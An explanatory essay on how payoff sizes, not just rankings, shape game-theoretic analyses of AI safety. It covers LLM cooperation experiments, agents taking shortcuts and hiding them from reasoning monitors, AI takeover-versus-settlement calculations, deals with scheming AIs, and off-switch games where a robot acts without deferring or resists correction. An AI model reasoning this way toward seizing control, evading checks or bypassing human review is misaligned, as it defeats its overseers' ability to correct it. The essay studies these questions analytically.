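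The next table varies T and keeps the other payoffs at R=3,000, P=1,000 and S=0.

| T | Probability of another round needed | Cooperation index | Average from taking turns | Can basic negative rights prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3,100** | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1,550 | No |
| **3,999** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2,000 | No |
| **5,000** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2,500 | Yes |
| **50,000** | 0.96 | 0.04 | 25,000 | Yes |

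As T rises, cooperation in repeated play becomes harder, but basic negative rights begin to work. A policymaker who knows only that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot tell which of these remedies to try. Putting the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 into the formulas does not help, because they always give a required probability of 0.5 and an index of 0.33, whatever the real payoffs are.

### Multiplying every payoff

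If we multiply every payoff by ten, the factor cancels out of both formulas. The multiplication also doesn't change which gambles the players prefer, so in theory they should behave as before.

This prediction is hard to test with people because experimenters pay them in money, and ten times the money may not be worth ten times as much to them. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* and report that the size of the stakes affects human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stakes usually have modest effects on human choices, and these effects depend on the task and on whether the stakes are large compared with people's incomes.

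Han and colleagues tested the prediction on language models. Two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation, instructed to keep their total penalty low. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used five models and five languages, and told each player it was either cooperative or selfish. This produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

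The share of cooperative choices changed with the scale in all five models.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, the average over all five varied by only 15 percentage points. The largest changes occurred among the smallest penalties, many of them decimals such as 0.06. Han and colleagues could not separate the effect of a penalty's small size from the effect of how the number is written.

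The scale also changed how the models responded to their instructions. When no penalty was above 1, all five cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish one at every scale. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave with different payoffs, even in the same game.

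Comparisons between languages need more care. The Arabic and Chinese instructions listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. If a model treated the numbers as rewards, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two actions would swap roles, and the study would count the model's defections as cooperation. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts. Their comparisons of scales within a language are still valid because the wording stayed the same. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

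*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested three older models in two languages at three scales. It also found that cooperation depended on the size of the incentives.

Scale does matter in some models of evolution, where players in a finite population tend to copy others who do better, and larger payoffs make this copying less random. Han and colleagues calculated that players who always defect would become more common as the scale rises. Taken together, the language models showed the opposite trend, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The comparison is only rough, since the evolutionary model describes strategies spreading through a population, while the experiment used fixed language models.

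### Changing the ratios

Changing the relative sizes of the payoffs should affect behaviour, at least when something links one player's choice to the other's. In repeated play, the link is the threat of future defection. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied a different link in games played once. Each model was told how similar, as a percentage, the other player's decision-making was to its own. The payoffs were T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0, and the models had to maximise their own points.

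A model might reason that if it switches from cooperation to defection, the other player will do the same with probability s, where s is the similarity. Cooperating gives it R. Defecting gives it P if the other switches too and T if not, or sP + (1 − s)T on average. Cooperation is at least as good if

s ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This condition is the same as the one for repeated play, except that similarity replaces the probability of another round. With these payoffs, the threshold is 50 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash derived the same formula in one of its written explanations.

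Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning. Some accept a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Others object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defection remains dominant however similar the players are.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. That included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, which both often cooperated in Han and colleagues' ten-round games. When Kundu and colleagues added the similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100.

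The team then varied the payoffs for five of the models. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no clear difference. This is compatible with the ten-round experiment, where the largest changes came from penalties much smaller than those in the original game. Each result rests on only ten answers per setting, so the team could have missed small effects.

Kundu and colleagues changed the ratios by giving each player a bonus whenever the other cooperated. A bonus of 3 raises T to 6 and R to 5 but leaves P and S unchanged. The threshold falls to 20 per cent, and a larger bonus lowers it to about 10 per cent. Although T has doubled, the temptation is weaker, because defecting still gains only 1 while the loss from joint defection has grown from 1 to 4. The rise in the cooperation index from 0.33 to 0.67 is consistent with this.

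Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma responded much as the formula predicts, and now cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. Claude began to cooperate at lower similarity than before but still stopped when similarity was very high, and GPT-5.4 mini continued to defect. The payoffs therefore helped to predict behaviour only for models that treated similarity as a reason to cooperate.

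Kundu and colleagues also ran a version that described the outcomes only by rank. Ranks alone don't determine a threshold, yet the models behaved much as they had with the original payoffs, except that they cooperated less at intermediate levels of similarity. The behavior was similar because the models, in their written reasoning, replaced the ranks with numbers of their own, usually the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 or a rescaled version of them. Chupilkin had left out numerical payoffs partly to discourage this kind of arithmetic, but in this experiment the models did it even without being given numbers.

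## How sure each side must be of the other

When a player's better action depends on what the other player does, as in Stag Hunt, Chicken and Trust/Check, the player has to judge how likely the other is to take each action. The sizes of the payoffs determine how sure the player needs to be.

### The belief threshold

Suppose a player is choosing between actions A and B. If the other player does X, A is better by an amount G. If the other player does Y, B is better by an amount L. Let q be the probability of Y. Choosing A instead of B then gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so A is better on average if

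(1 − q)G > qL,

which rearranges to

q < G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold, the probability of the other player's action at which a player's own best action changes. For example, suppose that choosing A over the alternative gains a player 1 if the other player chooses X and loses 4 if the other player chooses Y. The threshold is then 1/5, so the player should choose A only if the chance of Y is below 20 per cent.

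The threshold depends only on differences between one player's payoffs, so rescaling them does not change it. But the ranks do not supply those differences. If we treat the ranks as payoffs in Stag Hunt, Chicken or Trust/Check, G and L are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5 for every player, because the ranks are spaced one unit apart. Other payoffs in the same order can put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

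In some games, the ranks narrow down how sure one side must be of the other. In Supervise or Delegate, the user chooses between the best and worst outcomes if the agent proceeds without asking, and between the two middle outcomes if it asks. The gap between the best and worst outcomes must be larger than the gap between the middle two, so supervising is better unless the probability that the agent asks is above some threshold greater than 0.5.

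### Stag Hunt between humans and an AGI

Hunting stag gains R − T against a stag hunter and loses P − S against a hare hunter. It is therefore the better choice if the probability that the other player hunts hare is below

(R − T)/(R − T + P − S).

In one extension of Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AGI have come to depend on each other. The AGI needs people to maintain its data centres, and much of people's prosperity depends on the AGI, so an attack by either side destroys things the attacker wants. The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured, and the human's is listed first.

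| Deep integration | AGI Ignores | AGI Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans Ignore** | 4,000, 4,000 | 0, 3,000 |
| **Humans Attack** | 2,000, 0 | 500, 500 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which holding back, or ignoring the other side, corresponds to hunting stag. Humans get 2,000 more by holding back than by attacking if the AGI also holds back, and 500 less if it attacks. They should therefore hold back unless the chance of an attack exceeds 2,000/2,500, or 80 per cent. The AGI gains 1,000 or loses 500 by holding back, so its threshold is 67 per cent.

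Now suppose that humans lose everything they value if they are attacked while holding back, so their payoff is −100,000 instead of 0. This was already their worst outcome, so every rank stays the same. But the possible loss from holding back rises to 100,500, and the threshold falls to 2,000/102,500, or about 0.02.

Suppose humans think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AGI will attack. With the original payoffs, holding back is worth 3,600 to them on average and attacking is worth 1,850. With the changed payoff, holding back is worth −6,400. A human attack means shutting down or retraining the AGI, so people who agree on the ranks and on the probability could still disagree about whether to leave it running.

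The AGI's threshold remains 0.67, but an AGI that knows how much humans stand to lose has reason to expect them to attack. If it thinks this more than 67 per cent likely, it does better to attack too. Humans can reduce this danger by limiting the damage an attack could do. If independent power supplies and offline backups raised the humans' payoff from −100,000 to −1,000, their threshold would rise to 2,000/3,500, or 0.57, even if the AGI's goals stayed the same.

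The peace in Salib and Goldstein's trade argument can also be fragile. After 1,667 deals, peace is worth only 1 more to each side than a successful attack. If mutual attack is still worth 1,000 and defeat 0, a side that keeps the peace does better than it would by attacking by 1 if the other side keeps the peace too, and worse by 1,000 if the other side attacks. It should therefore keep the peace only if the chance of an attack is below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This threshold rises to 0.5 at 2,000 deals and 0.8 at 3,000.

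A similar change can happen in reverse. Another version of the extended model pairs an AGI with the lab that built it. While the AGI depends on the lab, it gets 4,000 from peace, 1,500 from attacking a lab that ignores it, 200 from mutual attack and 0 from being attacked while it holds back. Its threshold is 2,500/2,700, or 0.93. If the AGI becomes more self-sufficient, so that attacking a lab that ignores it yields 3,900 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls to 100/300, or 0.33. The game remains a Stag Hunt until that payoff exceeds 4,000, so an analyst who tracked only the label would miss most of the decline.

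### Risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria such as the two in Stag Hunt. In a symmetric game, an action is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to take either action. Stag is therefore risk-dominant if its threshold is below 0.5.

If the players have different thresholds, the peaceful equilibrium is risk-dominant when their thresholds add up to more than 1. In the deep-integration table, the sum is 1.47. If humans lose 100,000 when defeated, the sum falls to about 0.69 and mutual attack becomes risk-dominant, although both sides still prefer peace.

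The deep-integration game also has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, the AGI attacking with probability 0.8 and humans with probability 0.67. The 0.8 is the human threshold, the chance of an AGI attack at which humans would be indifferent between their two actions. A higher threshold means that humans can tolerate more doubt about the AGI before attacking becomes their better option, so these figures are not a forecast of war.

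*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* shows how far a threshold can move within the "absolutely stable" class. Its authors begin with a Stag Hunt that uses the ranks as payoffs. Their threshold applies to perceived similarity, the probability that the other player makes the same choice as oneself, and stag is better above it. The formula is

(T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

Replacing the 4 with 100 makes the similarity threshold 2/100, or 0.02. Replacing the 1 with −100 instead makes it 103/105, or 0.98.

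A player who takes the other's choice as given should hunt stag in the first version unless the chance that the other hunts hare exceeds 0.99, and in the second only if that chance is below about 0.01. Rapoport and Guyer's rules don't use these thresholds. They predict that both players will hunt stag in both versions, however much a player would lose if the other hunted hare.

### Stag Hunts played for money

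Experiments with people show that changing the payoffs can greatly change behaviour even when the ranks stay the same. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) showed students 16 Stag Hunts at once, with the actions labelled only "1" and "2". The students played all 16 games in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. One randomly chosen game determined their pay, at $35 per 100 points.

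R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. In the eight games below, the payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, as in the Stag Hunt described at the start. The threshold is the highest chance of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. The percentages come from the 70 students in the main version of the experiment.

| T | S | Threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
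|---|---|---|---|---|
| **65** | 40 | 0.56 | 73% | 84% |
| **65** | 30 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| **65** | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| **65** | 10 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| **85** | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| **85** | 30 | 0.14 | 51% | 21% |
| **85** | 20 | 0.11 | 39% | 11% |
| **85** | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |

All eight games are absolutely stable, but by the last round the share of students choosing stag ranged from 9 to 84 per cent. The range was much narrower in the first round, so experience made the payoffs matter more. A student who keeps meeting partners who choose hare has good reason to switch to hare, which gives the next partner a reason to switch too.

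For a given T, more students chose stag as the threshold rose, but this did not always hold when T differed. Half chose stag when T was 85, S was 40 and the threshold was 0.20, but only a tenth did when T was 65, S was 10 and the threshold was 0.33. S predicts the last-round choices in these eight games better than the threshold does, perhaps because the students paid particular attention to what they would get if they hunted stag alone.

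Risk dominance did not reliably predict players' choices either. When T was 45 and S was 20, stag was risk-dominant, but only 40 per cent chose it in the last round. In another game where stag was risk-dominant, more than 90 per cent of one group of students were choosing stag by the end, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of another group. A threshold gives the choice a player should make given a belief about the other player, but it does not determine that belief, which can depend on whom the player has met.

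Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether a dislike of risk explained the students' choices. They paid a second set of students in chances of winning $35, so that 60 points meant a 60 per cent chance. A player who cares only about winning the prize should then maximise average points, however much they dislike gambling with money. By the last round, the second set did not differ significantly from the first.

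How the researchers presented the games did affect students' choices. With T at 65 and S at 20, students who played only this game chose stag much more often than those who played all 16 together, even though stag was not risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues also combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments in which participants played one game at a time. There too, stag was more common when the threshold was higher. But among games with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

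Some of those experiments varied the payoffs without changing the threshold. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) used three games that all had a threshold of 0.2 but differed in how much payoff a player lost by choosing the worse action. Two of the games also had the same payoff ranks. The size of this loss helped to explain how people played, so even a player's exact threshold leaves out something that affects behaviour.

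A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, tested the effect of the payoff lost by choosing the worse action separately from that of the actions' relative riskiness, measured by how widely the payoffs of one action vary compared with those of the other. Raising the loss alone had no effect on how often people chose each action, but changing the relative riskiness had a large effect. Someone using these games to predict behaviour would therefore want to know the payoffs themselves as well as the threshold.

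### Chicken with a costly crash

In Chicken, driving on gains T − R if the other driver swerves and loses S − P if the other also drives on. It pays only if the chance that the other drives on is below

(T − R)/(T − R + S − P).

Suppose a user and an AI agent both want to update a customer database, and each can go ahead or wait. Each most wants to go ahead alone (4). The second-best outcome is that both wait, since they can then agree on an order (3). The third is waiting while the other goes ahead (2). The worst is that both go ahead and their changes clash (1).

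With the ranks as payoffs, the threshold is 1/2, so the user should go ahead if the agent is more likely than not to wait. But a clash could destroy the only copy of the records. If the payoff from a clash is −997, the threshold is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001, so the user should wait unless the chance that the agent goes ahead is below one in a thousand. If the system can undo a clash almost instantly, the payoff might be 1.9. The threshold is then 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the user can go ahead even if the agent probably will too.

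Making a disaster worse therefore has opposite effects in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the disaster happens when both players are aggressive, so a greater loss is a reason to hold back. In the human-AGI Stag Hunt, the disaster for humans is being attacked while holding back, so a greater loss is a reason to attack first. To settle which response is right, people need to agree on which combination of actions would cause an AI catastrophe, not only that it would be terrible.

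In Chicken, the other player can take advantage of caution. If the user would lose the records in a clash and the agent would lose almost nothing, even a slight chance that the agent will go ahead is enough to make the user wait. An agent that can predict this does better to go ahead. The user then avoids a clash but gets the second-worst outcome, while the agent gets its favourite.

### When it pays to check an agent's work

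Trusting an agent saves the user the cost of checking careful work, which we can call k. If the agent has taken a shortcut, trusting costs the user the loss that checking would have prevented, L. Trusting is therefore better only if the chance of a shortcut is below

k/(k + L).

If L equals k, as it does when we use the ranks as payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. Equal values might be reasonable for a script that sorts holiday photos, where a hidden fault wastes about as much time as a check takes. For software that pays salaries, L might be 999 times k, and the threshold would be 0.001. A user who believes that 1 repair in 100 is a shortcut should trust the agent's repairs to the photo script but check its repairs to the salary software.

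L also depends on how many shortcuts the check catches. A check that misses many prevents less loss, which raises the threshold. If it catches too few to be worth the time, trusting becomes the dominant strategy, as in the version where "Check" means a glance.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now provides figures to compare with these thresholds. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the rate for Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0 per cent. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker. If q is the rate of shortcuts, checking is worthwhile once L is more than (1 − q)/q times k.

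| Model | Runs with cheating | Checking pays if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% | 124 times k |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% | 23 times k |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% | 11.5 times k |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% | 0.96 times k |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% | 0.59 times k |

If L equals k, a user should trust the top three models in the table and check the other two. If L is 999 times k, the user should check all five, because even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, is eight times the threshold. The payoffs can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The rates in the table are averages over test scenarios, and an agent's rate on a particular user's tasks could be much higher or lower.

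Researchers who count shortcuts by reading a model's written reasoning can undercount them. In a small Google training run that put pressure on this reasoning, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

### Why an agent need not follow the equilibrium

In the only equilibrium of Trust/Check, both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions are equally good on average. For the user, this is true when the agent takes a shortcut with probability k/(k + L), so that is the agent's shortcut rate in equilibrium, and it depends only on the user's payoffs.

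The user's checking rate depends on the agent's payoffs in the same way. Suppose an agent that takes a shortcut gains g if the user trusts it and loses h if the user checks. The agent is indifferent between taking the shortcut and not taking it when the chance of a check is g/(g + h). With the ranks as payoffs, g and h are both 1, so the user checks half the time.

If a developer raises the penalty for a detected shortcut, h, from 1 to 9, the user's equilibrium checking rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent, but the shortcut rate stays the same. The shortcut rate doesn't fall because if the agent became more careful, the user would stop checking, and the agent would gain from shortcuts again. If hidden faults become more harmful, the shortcut rate falls and the checking rate stays the same.

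The prediction is even stranger in Chicken. Suppose a clash is worth −997 to the user, while the agent's payoffs equal the ranks. In the randomised equilibrium, the agent goes ahead only 0.1 per cent of the time and the user goes ahead half the time, although the user has far more to lose from a clash. Each side's frequency makes the other indifferent between going ahead and giving way, but going ahead half the time is poor advice for the user if the agent behaves in any other way.

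The equilibrium describes Trust/Check only if something adjusts the agent's shortcut rate to each user's payoffs. Once its training has finished, a model may well take shortcuts at much the same rate whether a fault would spoil a photo album or a payroll. It may not know how burdensome a check is for the user, and it may never learn whether the user checked.

Gray Swan's results also fit the equilibrium badly. The models all faced the same scenarios, so the user's payoffs were the same for each. If those payoffs alone determined the shortcut rate, every model would have had the same rate, but the rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. Much of that range must come from differences between the models, including how their developers trained them.

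If the agent's policy is fixed, the user no longer needs to check unpredictably. The user should check every time if the shortcut rate is above the threshold and never if it is below. Random checks still make sense if the agent responds to the prospect of a check, or if the developer trains the next version using the shortcuts that users catch.

Checks also help a user who does not yet know how often the agent takes shortcuts. If the threshold is 0.5, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below it after five sound repairs in a row, provided that the tasks are similar and the checks catch every shortcut. If the threshold is 0.001, the user needs about 3,000 sound repairs in a row.

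## When an outcome or a preference is uncertain

Even a player who knows what the other will do may not know the outcome. An AI's attack on humans could succeed or fail, so the cell for that attack in a payoff table is a gamble. Many safety questions involve choosing between a gamble and a more certain option. A company can release a model that is probably safe, or hold it back. An agent can carry out a plan that its user would probably like, or ask first.

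As the coin toss in the first section showed, ranks are not enough to make such a choice, because they leave out how much better one outcome is than another.

### A gamble for control

Suppose an AI ranks seizing control first, a negotiated settlement second and defeat third. If an attempt to seize control succeeds with probability p, it is worth p × victory + (1 − p) × defeat on average. This is more than the settlement is worth if

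p > (settlement − defeat)/(victory − defeat).

Suppose defeat is worth 0 to the AI and victory is worth 100. If the settlement is worth 90, the AI gains by rebelling only if its chance of success is above 0.9. If the settlement is worth 10, a chance above 0.1 is enough. An AI with a 0.5 chance would settle in the first case and rebel in the second, although it ranks the outcomes the same way in both. The right-hand side of the formula is the settlement's utility on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, with defeat at 0 and victory at 1, and a ranking shows only that this utility lies between the two.

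The AI may also doubt that humans will keep their side of the settlement. If a broken settlement is as bad as defeat, the threshold is multiplied by the probability, in the AI's view, that humans will keep it. With a settlement worth 90 and a 50 per cent chance that humans honour it, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so the AI with an even chance of winning now rebels.

### What a settlement would cost

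Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out what humans would have to offer two different AIs. One values resources in proportion to their amount. If it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, it will accept nothing less than half the universe. The other has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. This utility rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so that $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98 and the whole universe is worth 1. Forethought assumes that this AI also has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and that it sees a 51 per cent chance of humans paying what they promise. An offer of x dollars is then enough if

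0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394, or roughly ten cents a day.

Both AIs prefer the universe to $394 and $394 to nothing, so the difference in price comes entirely from the sizes of their payoffs. But no payment gives the cheaper AI a utility above 1, so even that AI cooperates only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of victory would rebel whatever humans offered.

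Real AIs would probably not be so easy to satisfy, according to *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People want only so much oxygen, but their wish for a better world has no limit, so neither do their wants as a whole. Similarly, an AI with many goals would want all the resources there are if just one of those goals were unlimited. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could use more resources to become more certain that the car was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

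Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes a similar point by comparing a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault. A superintelligence that captured the Sun's energy would give up less than a billionth of its income by letting sunlight through to Earth. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he would not give that away just because someone asked.

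These arguments are about ranks. They give reasons to think that an AI would always prefer more resources to fewer, but the AI that would settle for $394 has that preference too. Whether an AI would gamble for more depends on how much of the value of victory comes from its unlimited goals. Suppose a settlement fully meets its limited goals and does almost nothing for its unlimited ones. The threshold is then 0.9 if the limited goals account for nine tenths of the value of victory, and 0.1 if they account for one tenth.

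The threshold stops mattering once an AI can take everything without risk, because any preference for more is then enough reason to take it. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is in that position, since it risks nothing by denying Earth sunlight. Forethought's proposal concerns AIs that might lose, so both sides can be right about AIs of different strength.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers still weaker AIs, with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. At those odds, even an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would do better to accept slightly more than 1 per cent of what it would gain by succeeding, if it trusted humans to pay. Redwood Research regards this trust as the main obstacle and suggests that a foundation could hold the payments, so that the AI would not have to rely on the company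 that built it.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends granting an AI's easily satisfied wishes as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously, because refusing them gives the AI a needless reason to work against its developers. It concedes that this would not restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

The AI could also break a deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines humans letting an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe, and predicts that the AI would not deliver. This is a serious objection to any deal that makes the AI unbeatable before it has to keep its side. The objection is weaker against a daily wage, which the AI would lose if it rebelled and failed.

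### How current models treat gambles

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, meaning they chose whichever option was worth more on average. But the size of the stakes affected their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but when it was worth $10 million, the model would give up about 8 per cent of that value for certainty. For Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5 to 15 per cent.

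One scenario resembles the choice between settling and seizing control. An AI is allowed to make some of every 100 decisions without human review. It can accept a guaranteed number or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. In the answers that Mikaelson and colleagues quote, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averages 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that a framework containing errors was a bad one to work under.

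If that explanation is accurate, Opus 5 may not have preferred more autonomy to less, rather than simply being cautious about something it wanted. Mikaelson and colleagues note that models' explanations can be unreliable, and that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts when it has a real opportunity to break a rule. They tested only even odds, whereas many safety questions involve very small chances of very large losses.

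Developers may be able to choose a model's attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent with the utility function that Forethought uses and trained four models to behave as described. Such an agent prefers an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 to a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000 when losing either bet costs $70,000. When the team changed the format of the questions, the best description-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as such an agent would in 90 and 95 per cent of cases. Versions trained directly on the original format did so in 46 to 57 per cent. With the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and one Gemma model trained on a description became too cautious.

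These results make the proposal more plausible, but the largest gamble remains untested because nobody can safely test whether an AI would stay cautious if it had a real opportunity to take over.

### The off-switch game

An AI that wants only what its user wants can still face a gamble, because it may not know the user's preferences. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when such an AI would let a human switch it off.

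In the game, a robot with a plan can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is the human's utility. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth an amount that only the human knows.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents the robot's uncertainty with two probabilities, that the plan is good and that the human judges correctly. If the plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human would allow the good plan and stop the bad one.

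Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9(1 − e) × 10 − 0.1e × 10 = 9 − 10e.

This is more than 8 only if e, the human's error rate, is below 0.1. Above that rate, the robot serves the human better by not asking.

The limit of 10 per cent depends on how bad a bad plan is. The next table changes only that number.

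| Value of a bad plan | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is best if the human errs less than | Otherwise the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 8.9 | 9 | 1.1% | Acts |
| **−10** | 8 | 9 | 10% | Acts |
| **−90** | 0 | 9 | 50% | Acts or switches off |
| **−1,000** | −91 | 9 | 8.3% | Switches off |

In every row, the robot prefers a good plan to being off, and being off to a bad plan. But this ranking does not show how competent a human must be for the robot to defer, or what the robot will do if the human falls short. As the possible harm gets worse, the robot becomes more willing to ask up to a point, then less willing, because asking a human who might approve a disaster by mistake is more dangerous than taking no action.

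Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the plan's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes we would not want a robot to defer, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

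They therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives, but they warn that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies keeps asking about things it could have done well by itself. Another limitation is that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

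### Extensions and replies

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's best choice depends on five quantities. These are the probability q that the plan is good, its average gain G if good, its average loss L if bad, and the probabilities a and b that the human allows a good plan and a bad one. Deferring is worth

qaG − (1 − q)bL.

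The kind of mistake a human makes therefore matters as well as the number of mistakes. In the original example, deferring to a strict reviewer who stops every bad plan but also 12 per cent of good ones is worth 7.92, so the robot does better to act without asking. Deferring to a lax reviewer who allows every good plan and half the bad ones is worth 8.5, so the robot does better to ask. If a bad plan has a payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, deferring to the strict reviewer is still worth 7.92 and becomes the best choice, while deferring to the lax reviewer is worth −41.

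Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as a rational player with the opposite preferences. The robot is then in a no-conflict game if the human judges correctly and a pure-conflict game if not, and it has to choose without knowing which game it is in. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that people who make mistakes are not trying to harm themselves. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead models a human who is rational within limits. Its result is similar to that of the original off-switch game: the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

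A human can also look irrational because of how the questions are asked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who must choose between two options they cannot compare and picks differently on different days. These choices look inconsistent, so a robot that learns from them has less reason to defer to the person. The paper proposes letting people answer that they cannot choose.

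Other replies concern what the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code works with, and only the user knows which version is running. The assistant's best policy can be to sometimes run the code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. Neth adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI might not value learning about our preferences, or might not be certain that what it learned from us was true. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey showed that a robot with mistaken initial beliefs about human values or rationality can resist correction even though it follows the original design.

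The robot and the human in this game have exactly the same interests, so a label such as "no conflict" would fit. The robot may still bypass the human, and their shared interests do not determine which of them should decide when either could be wrong.

### Outcomes that cannot be undone

The worst outcome, ranked 1, might be a wasted hour or human extinction. The formula for the AI's gamble also applies to a company deciding whether to release an agent. Suppose success is worth 10 and holding the agent back is worth 0. If failure wastes an hour and is worth −1, the company should release the agent if the chance of success is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If failure is worth −1,000,000, the company should release it only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 100,000.

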